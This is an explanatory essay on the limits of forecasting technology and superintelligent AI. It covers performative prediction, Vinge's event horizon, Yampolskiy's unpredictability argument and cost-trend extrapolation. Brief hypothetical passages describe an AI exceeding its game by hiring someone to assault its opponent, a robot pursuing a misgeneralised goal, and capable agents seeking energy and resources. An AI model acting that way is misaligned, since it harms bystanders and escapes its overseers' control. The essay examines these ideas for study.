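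Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. The simplest is "Is your answer no?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, because a correct answer would have to equal its own negation. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes such results as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

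Wolpert turns this self-referential problem into a question about the outside world. In a deterministic universe, each state at noon leads to one state next Tuesday. H is the set of Tuesday states that follow from noon states in which the device displays "yes". At noon, the device is asked whether the universe will be outside H on Tuesday. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The argument does not depend on chaos or quantum theory, and programming the right answer into the device beforehand would not help.

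Another theorem shows that if two devices can be set up independently of each other, at least one cannot infer the other's answer. If each could, someone could set the first to give the same answer as the second (Y₁ = Y₂) and the second to give the opposite answer to the first (Y₂ = −Y₁), which is a contradiction. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, gives a similar result for scientists, showing that even a classical universe without chaos cannot contain two who are both infallible in their calculations about it.

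For any given quantity in Wolpert's framework, some possible device infers it, so his theorems do not identify any fact about the future that no predictor could infer. He remarks that the limits often do not matter, because people want to predict particular things, not everything. He rules out an infallible general-purpose forecaster, which few people who forecast technology claim to be. A forecast that gives cheap fusion power a 60 per cent chance by 2060 is not the kind of claim his theorems refute.

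### Holmes, Moriarty and the published forecast

A more ordinary problem for forecasters of society is that people read their forecasts and react to them. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued at length in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would change economic activity and so necessarily invalidate itself.

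Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. The train stops once, at Canterbury. Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and watches him go past. If Moriarty had foreseen this, he would have stopped at Canterbury, and Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on to Dover. The reasoning continues without end because each man's choice depends on what he expects the other to predict.

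Morgenstern later found a way out with John von Neumann. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes to the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. The best strategy for each man is to choose at random. Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6. The chance that they end up in the same place is

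0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

If a newspaper printed all these figures that morning, neither man would gain by changing his plan. An exact forecast of where Holmes gets off would give him a reason to get off elsewhere if he read it, but a probabilistic forecast can stay accurate after he reads it.

Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped it come true. He did not think it made social prediction impossible, because experimenters in physics also disturb what they study. vmasrani gives the example of a tyre gauge, which lets out a little air as it measures the pressure. The analogy is fair but limited, because a mechanic knows roughly how much air a gauge lets out, whereas a forecaster may have little idea how strongly the public will respond.

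### Forecasts that remain true after publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who were studying prices, and Herbert Simon, who was studying elections, asked when a public forecast can still come true. Simon had in mind voters who join the expected winner (the bandwagon effect) or rally to the expected loser (the underdog effect). Let p be the announced chance of an event and R(p) the true chance once people have reacted to the announcement. A correct public forecast is a value of p for which

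R(p) = p.

Such a value always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the true chance jump. Because R(p) is a chance, it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a traffic service announces the chance of a jam on a coast road, and that some drivers stay at home when the chance is high. Let

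R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the service announces 0.8, which would be the true chance if nobody expected a jam, enough drivers stay at home to reduce it to 0.4. If it announces 0.4 the next day, more of them drive and the chance rises to 0.6. If the service always announces the previous day's true chance, its announcements run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on. They converge on the correct value, 0.8/1.5 or about 0.533, each one half as far from it as the one before and on the opposite side. A service that knew R could have solved the equation and announced 0.533 on the first day.

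Trial and error does not always work. If R(p) = 1 − p, the correct announcement is 0.5, but a service that starts at 0.8 will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition for convergence in *Performative Prediction* (2020), a paper about machine-learning models whose predictions change the data that engineers later use to retrain them. If engineers retrain a model repeatedly on the data that its last version produced, its distance from a stable version shrinks at each round by at least the factor

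εβ/γ

provided that this is less than 1. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how sensitive the training is to shifts in the data, and γ how sharply the model's error rises as one moves away from the best fit. For the traffic service, if it measures its error by the usual squared difference, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.5, so the error halves each day.

If any of the paper's conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. For example, if the alternating traffic service averages the results of its first two days, 0.2 and 0.8, it gets 0.5, which is correct.

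These methods need many rounds, which a traffic service has because it gets a new result every day. A transformative technology arrives only once. Forecasters can revise a published date as often as they like, but they can't see how the event would have turned out under each revision. They would have to know R in advance, which requires a good theory of how governments, firms and the public respond to forecasts. The theorem therefore answers Morgenstern's claim that a public forecast *necessarily* invalidates itself, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved.

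### When no announcement is correct

The theorem fails if people react abruptly. Suppose a town lies below a dam, and the operator lowers the reservoir whenever the public forecast of a flood is at least 0.5. The chance of a flood is 0.1 if he lowers the reservoir and 0.8 if he doesn't. Any forecast of 0.5 or more is therefore too high, because it prompts him to act, and any lower forecast is too low, because he does nothing. Since no forecast can be correct, better data or a better computer would not help the forecaster, as with the device that does the opposite.

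Relief agencies also act on a threshold when they send food ahead of a storm, but unlike the dam operator, they do not change the event being forecast. Announcing 0.8 would probably save the town, but anyone who later checked the forecaster's record would count it as a false alarm.

This problem has several possible solutions. If the operator hears the forecast in private, "0.1, because you are about to lower the reservoir" could be correct. He could also respond less abruptly. If his chance of acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.4 to certainty at 0.6, R becomes continuous and the correct announcement is about 0.49. Trial and error would not find it, because R falls so steeply there that each correction overshoots by more than the last. The best option is usually a conditional forecast. "The chance is 0.8 if the operator does nothing and 0.1 if he lowers the reservoir" is true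 whatever he decides, and it gives him the information he most needs.

### Moore's law and other targets

Some forecasts make themselves more likely to come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the early 1990s, the American semiconductor industry, later joined by chip makers abroad, published roadmaps that assumed progress would continue at about this pace and set out what materials and manufacturing equipment would have to achieve by particular years.

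The schedule mattered because a chip factory needs machines from many suppliers. A firm that finished its machine two years before the others would have no buyers, and one that finished two years late would lose its customers. Each firm therefore had a reason to meet the forecast if it expected the others to meet it. Moore came to describe his law as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In such a case R rises with p, and several announcements may be correct. Take, purely as an illustration,

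R(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Announced chances of 0, 0.5 and 1 that the industry will meet its target are all correct. If the first announced chance is 0.6, the true chance is 0.648. Announcing 0.648 raises the true chance to about 0.72, and further announcements move it towards 1. If the first announced chance is 0.4, the true chance is 0.352, and further announcements move it towards 0. Either of two forecasters with opposite opinions could end up with an excellent record if the industry listened to that forecaster.

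Accuracy is a poor test of insight when a forecaster can influence the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, in which a predictor fits the world as it is, from *steering*, in which it moves the world towards something easier to predict. They compare a stable prediction to an echo chamber because the data it produces give no reason to change it, even though a different prediction might have had a smaller error. A forecast can become self-fulfilling without anyone intending it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, an online forum post, describes a thought experiment in which operators repeatedly ask a forecasting machine the same question, and the machine takes its own earlier answers into account. The operators stop when the answers stop changing, and so settle on a self-fulfilling forecast that neither they nor the machine sought.

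Shared expectations helped firms coordinate on improvements that were physically possible, but chips had already kept close to Moore's pace for a quarter of a century before the first roadmap. Expectations also made little difference where an improvement was not physically possible. Around 2005, processor clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips got too hot, even though Intel had expected speeds to rise for years to come.

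Public forecasts of transformative AI could speed up its development or slow it down. An investor who reads that it is ten years away may fund it, while a government may respond to the same forecast by restricting it. The roadmaps are good evidence about Moore's law because they show that firms planned around the forecast. Comparable evidence for AI would be a budget or regulation that decision-makers justified by citing a forecast, together with some reason to think they would otherwise have decided differently. A rise in spending after a bold forecast is not enough, since an impressive new system may have persuaded the forecaster and the investors separately. Forecasts plausibly affect AI development, but the size of the effect is unknown, as is whether they speed it up or slow it down on balance.

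This uncertainty matters most for forecasts that give a single date, because the date depends on how people respond to the forecast. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by giving one date for a case where investment keeps growing and another for a case where governments restrict it. Readers may still influence which case occurs, but that would not make either forecast wrong.

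## Predicting something more intelligent than the predictor

In Popper's proof about calculating machines, a faster machine can predict a slower one by finishing the calculation first. People forecasting what follows a singularity are in the opposite position, because they would have to predict minds better than their own. Vernor Vinge's event horizon thesis holds that they cannot make such forecasts.

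### A date for the unknowable

Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction. He had published a story about amplified intelligence and thought the important sequel would be about the first amplified human. When he tried to write something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is far more intelligent than the author, but can't write the ideas such a character would have. LessWrong, an online forum and reference site on reasoning and AI, reproduces Vinge's account of the episode.

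Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) applied the same idea to forecasting. He wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued that natural selection tests designs slowly, by letting animals live or die, whereas people can test ideas in their heads. By analogy, minds that ran such tests much faster would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

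Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at any speed would reach human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The thesis that people cannot predict a more intelligent mind is most plausible for strong superhumanity, since people could follow the reasoning of a faster mind if they had enough time.

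In the same essay, Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave specific years because Charles Platt, another writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge kept to those dates in notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*.

Vinge's thesis concerns only what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives, so he could predict when it would arrive without contradicting himself. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware and the gap between existing computers and the brain.

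Vinge could not give a firm date because nobody knew how far computer hardware was from matching the brain. He described a 1992 workshop at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume, which could make the factor ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the first gap would take about 20 years, until 2012, and closing the second about 66 years, until 2058. Vinge thought that with the larger gap, superhuman intelligence might never arrive, because hardware progress would level off first. He also expected the software to need many false starts. These reasons for doubting a date do not depend on how intelligent the resulting machines would be.

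The essay is less consistent about the aftermath. Vinge predicted that progress would become much faster and that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. Both are coarse forecasts of what lies behind the wall. Replying to critics in 1998, he defended what he called a mild form of his claim, that technology in a superhuman world would be less knowable than it had been in the past. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. The mild form is easy to accept, but it implies only that forecasts will get worse.

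### Whoever could predict every move could play it

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers an argument for something stronger. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
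2. She can then make the same decisions herself.
3. She is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not always predict its moves.

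If the proof works, it shows that the person cannot predict *every* decision, which means that she gets at least one wrong. It does not follow that she gets most of them wrong. In many chess positions the best move is obvious, and a weak player will correctly expect a grandmaster to recapture a queen. Suppose that she predicts each move with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Her chance of predicting all 40 moves of a game is

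0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015.

A person predicting the moves of a stronger chess program is usually right about the next move but almost never about the whole game. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict systems more intelligent than they are better than chance. He adds that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but this does not follow from his proof. A programmer can guarantee that a chess program never makes an illegal move by checking each move against the rules before the program plays it, without predicting any of them. This is harder to do for AI in the wider world because nobody has a complete list of the actions to forbid.

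The second step also assumes that the person makes her predictions unaided and in time. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, restricts the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objects there that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is possible in principle, so the limit in this case is the amount of computation required. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

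Someone with a second copy of the chess machine could learn its move in advance by running the copy first. A forecaster can't use this method before a superintelligence exists, because she would have to build it to find out what it would do. The method would also be harder to use outside chess, because to match the original, the copy would need all the inputs the original was going to receive, including other people's reactions to its actions.

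The proof fails in very simple domains. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives this example but adds that the computer playing the game is a physical object in a complicated world. If it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, knowing perfect play would not help the opponent much.

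In an essay on AI safety, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from self-prediction. They argue that an intelligent system cannot be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If people had a simple procedure that predicted with certainty whether the system would do harm, the system could run it on itself and learn the result in advance, so no such procedure exists. The argument assumes that the procedure is simpler than the system and that the system can use it. They also concede that the argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction, since people often predict their own decisions with fair confidence.

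Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue in 2021 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run, because such an algorithm would also solve Turing's problem of determining which programs stop. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that, by the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only have to check the specific program they are using.

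### Less sure of the moves, surer of the result

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would do well. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Writers on AI call this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent gets better at something, an observer becomes less sure what it will do and more sure that it will succeed.

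Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the standard formula for her expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo system, two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point advantage raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a 400-point advantage to 0.91, and an 800-point advantage to 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. The calculation requires no knowledge of the moves, or even of the rules of chess. But ratings are based on past results, so a machine that has never played anyone has no rating.

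An observer can expect Deep Blue to win a chess game without knowing which moves it will make, even though the result depends entirely on the moves. A thought experiment on LessWrong illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On every turn, the observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer's expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

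Suppose that in some position one of two moves wins and the other loses, and the observer cannot tell which is which, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. Deep Blue can calculate far enough to find the winning move, so she is certain that it will win, although she does not know which move it will play. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin and wins half the time. If a game contains ten such positions in a row, Deep Blue finds the winning move in all of them, while RandomBlue does so on average once in 1,024 games. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move wins, a fact she does not know.

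She should also react differently to surprises. If Deep Blue plays a move that looks terrible, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

### When the goal is unknown

The reply works in chess because the observer knows that Deep Blue is trying to win and knows the rules. LessWrong's entry on the event horizon thesis states the first condition explicitly, saying that if people can predict a superintelligence's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them. In a comment that Yampolskiy reprints, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that knowing its goals might be enough to predict the world after a singularity in some detail. He argued that people will create the superintelligence and can influence its values, and that its technology will let it shape the world to fit those values. On this argument, a forecaster needs to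 work out which values its creators are likely to have.

That assumes the creators can give a machine the values they intend, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. Suppose engineers train a robot to find the red square in a maze, and it becomes very good at this. It may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors, and in the maze both goals produce the same behavior. Outside the maze, a robot that prefers red floors might paint the ground red if it had the paint. If "goal" means whatever the robot tends to bring about, knowing its goal already requires predicting its behavior. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that a goal written directly into the machine would solve the problem, but they see no sign that the most promising AI systems will have one.

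Engineers can test a machine in many situations and estimate how it will behave in new ones. Those estimates are weakest where the new situations differ most from the tests, and the period after a singularity would presumably be full of such situations. This is the best objection to using Vingean uncertainty to forecast, though it does not make prediction impossible.

Some forecasts need less information about goals. In an example from LessWrong, people find a huge alien machine containing metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that somebody had designed it to move energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the energy was for. More generally, energy and materials help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will probably try to get them. This forecast assumes that the agent pursues long-term goals. It also does not cover what the agent will do with the energy, which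 is what people would most like to know.

### When the rules are unknown

The second condition fails more often than the first, even between people. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but he couldn't make sense of a drawing of an air conditioner because he doesn't know the physics behind it. Arbital calls an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by methods that people would not recognise as good even if they saw them beforehand.

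If he trusted the designer, he could still predict that the house would get cooler, but not the electricity bill or the growth of large cities in deserts. Chess has no equivalent of these, because nobody needs to forecast anything beyond a win, a loss or a draw. Outside games, an agent that reliably achieves its goal also has many other effects, and confidence in its skill doesn't help predict them unless the goal covers them.

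Ratings also measure differences in skill, so the formula gives 0.5 for two equal players, however good they are. If several superintelligent systems with conflicting goals appeared at about the same time, an observer who knew all their goals would have no reason to expect any particular one to prevail. Bostrom thought economics would help in this case, because economic rationality would make the competing agents' behaviour partly predictable. An economist can often predict that competition will push a price down towards the cost of production without knowing which firm will win.

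### Bounds on any intelligence

The laws of physics limit what a superintelligence can do, just as the rules of chess limit even the best player. If nothing travels faster than light, a machine that sends a question to the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light years away, must wait at least 8.4 years for an answer. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people could make progress on forecasting a world dominated by AI by working out what physics rules out.

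Such forecasts are only as reliable as the physics behind them. Yampolskiy reprints the objection that the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, and that we have no special reason to think ours are the first true laws. Well-tested laws have a better record than this suggests, within the range where people have tested them. Engineers still use Newton's laws to plan most space flights, although Einstein replaced them as the fundamental theory. The forecasts also depend on their wording. One of Yampolskiy's sources is confident that no agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A chemist of 1850 who said that nobody would ever do it by any means would have been wrong, because physicists have since made minute amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators.

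Economic limits are often tighter than physical ones. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend six on analysis and design and four on following patients to see what happens to them. If a machine does the analysis and design s times as fast, the total in years is

4 + 6/s.

With s = 10 the medicine takes 4.6 years, and no value of s brings it below 4 years. A cleverer machine might learn the same thing without waiting for the patients, so this limit is less secure than the speed of light. But a forecaster who claims that the medicine will arrive in a month has to explain how the machine avoids the wait.

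Chaos would also limit a superintelligence's forecasts, because even much better measurements extend a weather forecast only a little. It might be hardly better than people at predicting events that depend on the weather on a particular day next year. It could instead make plans that work in any weather, which is often a better use of intelligence than forecasting. But the more an outcome depends on luck, the less confident an observer should be that the machine will succeed. Because backgammon uses dice, the better player loses far more often than in chess with a similar difference in skill, and skill makes no difference at an honest roulette wheel.

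A system's large-scale behavior can also be predictable when its details are not. Yampolskiy describes work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. For some of these, nobody knows a quicker way to find the exact future pattern than to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behavior of such grids without the detail. Their result shows that being unable to predict a system's individual steps does not imply being unable to predict anything about it. It does not establish that a society of superintelligent machines would have a simple large-scale description.

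### The arrival itself

The proof that a less intelligent predictor must fail applies to the decisions of a superintelligence, and there are no such decisions to predict before one exists. People will make the decisions that lead up to it, helped by machines less capable than the one they are trying to build. Many of these people will be more intelligent than the forecaster, but the same is true when forecasting most research. A journalist who cannot follow a physicist's calculations can still find out how much money a laboratory has and how its last three projects went.

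Vinge treated the singularity's arrival as something he could reason about. In 1998 he ranked the possibilities in a message that Hanson posted under the title *Singularity*. He put a very sudden arrival through large numbers of small connected devices first, and no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage complex software. By 2010 he thought that people knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, but that the run-up to it was a "more tractable question".

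The singularity is a less clear boundary for forecasting if machines surpass people in one field at a time. If a program designed chips better than any engineer, it could bring the singularity closer in ways no forecaster would have thought of. Forecasters would then face Vingean uncertainty even before the singularity, but only about the designs. They could still measure how much faster each new chip was than the last.

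The argument does apply to later dates in an intelligence explosion. The date of the first machine more intelligent than people depends on human researchers, but the date of the third depends on what the second thinks of. To predict the third date, a forecaster has to rely on constraints such as how long it takes to build a chip factory.

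## The case for forecasting from trends

An actuary can predict quite accurately how many of a million policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. People who think that the limits on technological forecasting are practical hope that invention works similarly. Popper, MacIntyre and Vinge were concerned with particular ideas that nobody has had yet, but a forecaster who extends a trend doesn't have to name any ideas. She takes something measurable, such as the price of a solar panel, and assumes that it will keep changing at about the same rate.

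Forecasting from trends could work when the results of many projects average out. Suppose that an industry runs 100 independent research projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of cutting the cost of its product by 1 per cent. Nobody knows which projects will succeed, but the number of successes averages 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. There is therefore about a 95 per cent chance that between 21 and 39 projects succeed, and that the cost falls by between 19 and 32 per cent. Averaging does not give this regularity to an industry that depends on one big project, or to one whose projects all rest on the same theory and so tend to succeed or fail together.

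Computer chess is a well-known success for this method. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. They did not need to know how the winning program would work. The paper treats this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have done badly. It suggests that the others aimed at something much vaguer, such as machine intelligence in general, which has no scale like the chess rating.

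### A random walk with drift

One correct forecast could be luck. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a single simple method on many technologies. The method uses only past costs, so it doesn't require forecasting the innovations themselves, which they admit might seem to be a contradiction in terms.

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. In their model,

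yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 per cent in a typical year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

In a random walk model, shocks to prices are permanent. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20 per cent more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price. Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treat each departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model gave better forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

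The forecaster has to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes. Her forecast for τ years ahead can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the variance of her error. Her estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and she repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast, which adds τ²K²/m. If she knows K, the total is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

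With m = 5, the expression in brackets is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for a forecast ten years ahead. The ten-year forecast therefore has 25 times the variance, and its typical error is five times as large. If K is 0.1, the forecaster will typically miss by about 12 per cent after one year and by a factor of 1.7 after ten.

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the historical record, m. A forecaster who looks further ahead than her data goes back is therefore uncertain mainly about the trend itself. More data reduces her error slowly. With 30 years of data instead of five, her typical error on a ten-year forecast is only a third lower.

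### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data came from a collection of cost records at the Santa Fe Institute. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The transistor's drift was −0.50, a fall of about 39 per cent a year, while American milk's was −0.02. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, which showed no improvement, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

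They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as its simplest form implies, probably because an unexpectedly good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the strength of this effect, and with θ = 0.63 the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at horizons from one to 20 years. They chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. However, a single value had to fit all twenty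 horizons, and there might not have been one that did. Averaging estimates from the separate technologies gave a θ of only 0.25, which did not fit.

Using a longer history reduced the errors, at least up to 16 years. One would expect this if each technology improved at a fairly steady rate, because old data would mislead a forecaster if the rate had wandered. Trends sometimes broke, and the measured errors include those cases. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. At the longest horizons, though, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, and few records were long enough to test forecasts that far ahead.

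The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at the whole record, including the years they went on to forecast. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which products would still be getting cheaper in 1990. Published cost records also exist mainly for products that stayed in production. Farmer and Lafond say that their results changed little when they left out various data, but such checks cannot account for technologies that failed before anyone recorded their costs.

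Their forecast for solar panels illustrates what the method can offer. The price per watt fell from about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, to $0.82 in 2013. Using 33 years of data, they forecast a further fall of about 10 per cent a year, with a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Their figures imply a middle estimate of about 15 cents for 2030 and a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to $1.19. The range is wide, but it could still help an investor choose between solar power and coal, whose real price has shown no long-term trend for 150 years.

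Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, attributes falling costs to accumulated production, so it forecasts cost from the total number of units produced so far instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up test, found that it beat the simple time trend only slightly. When one method forecast too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of a forecast.

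These results are evidence that people can forecast some aspects of technology. But they cover only the cost of existing products over at most 20 years, and a cost forecast leaves out most of what makes a technology transformative. Someone who extrapolated the trend in transistor prices in 1975 could have got the future cost of computing roughly right without imagining the web.

### Laws and trends

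Critics can accept all this and still object that trends don't support predictions as firmly as physical laws do. Vaden Masrani (the blogger vmasrani) made this objection in a dispute about longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to their effects on the distant future. He had cited Popper against longtermist forecasts. Max Daniel, a scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the climate in 2100 also depends on knowledge nobody has yet, such as how to build better batteries or capture carbon. Few people conclude for that reason that governments should ignore climate change.

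Daniel thought that forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate, but not fundamentally different. A climate scientist can say what will happen if present emissions continue. A forecaster of AI can likewise say what a computer with the power of a human brain will cost in a given year if Moore's law continues. It is hard to say what counts as the power of a brain, as it is to say at what point the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Nobody has seen human-level AI or six degrees of global warming.

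Masrani replied in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that the two kinds of forecast differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which stop. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will work the same way then. But a child who is one foot tall at one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Popper considered confusing trends with laws the central mistake of historicism. Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accuses futurists such as Kurzweil of the same confusion, though he objects to their claim that their exponential "laws" are scientific, not to the predictions themselves.

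Daniel and Masrani both cite *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted mass famine in the 1970s. Daniel blames such failures on planning only for the parts of the future that seem well defined. Masrani blames them on extrapolating population growth as if it were a law, while assuming that farming would not improve. These explanations are compatible, since population growth was the part that seemed well defined.

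Daniel's best reply is that physics alone cannot forecast the climate. Scientists can work out roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but the amount that people emit depends on population, income and technology. Any forecast for 2100 therefore includes trends that could stop. Masrani partly accepts this, since he is sceptical of climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead and allows people to extend trends, though not arbitrarily far. How far they can reasonably go is a question of degree, and hindcasts give a rough answer for costs. Known laws do not guarantee predictability either, since the weather obeys them and forecasts of it still fail after a few weeks.

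Masrani's best reply is that AI forecasters have to guess at the link between a trend and its consequences, as well as at the trend itself. A climate scientist who knows how much carbon dioxide will be in the air can use physics to estimate the warming, but a forecaster who knows how much computing power a dollar will buy in 2035 has no comparable theory of what machines will be able to do with it, let alone of how society will respond. This is a serious weakness in AI forecasts, but it is a practical limit, since a better theory could reduce it. It also does not justify Masrani's description of human-level AI within fifty years as a "completely nonsensical" prediction, because the possibility that a trend will stop makes a forecast uncertain, not meaningless.

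### A population forecast that reached infinity

Growth can itself speed up growth, and then a fitted trend can fail spectacularly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for the world's population that they had fitted to estimates going back about 2,000 years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity.

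Exponential growth never becomes infinite, because its rate stays the same. In von Foerster's formula, the rate rises with the population. If the exponent were exactly 1, the formula would be a solution of

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. Each doubling of the population then takes half as long as the one before. Starting in 1960, the first doubling takes about 33 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic.

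| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
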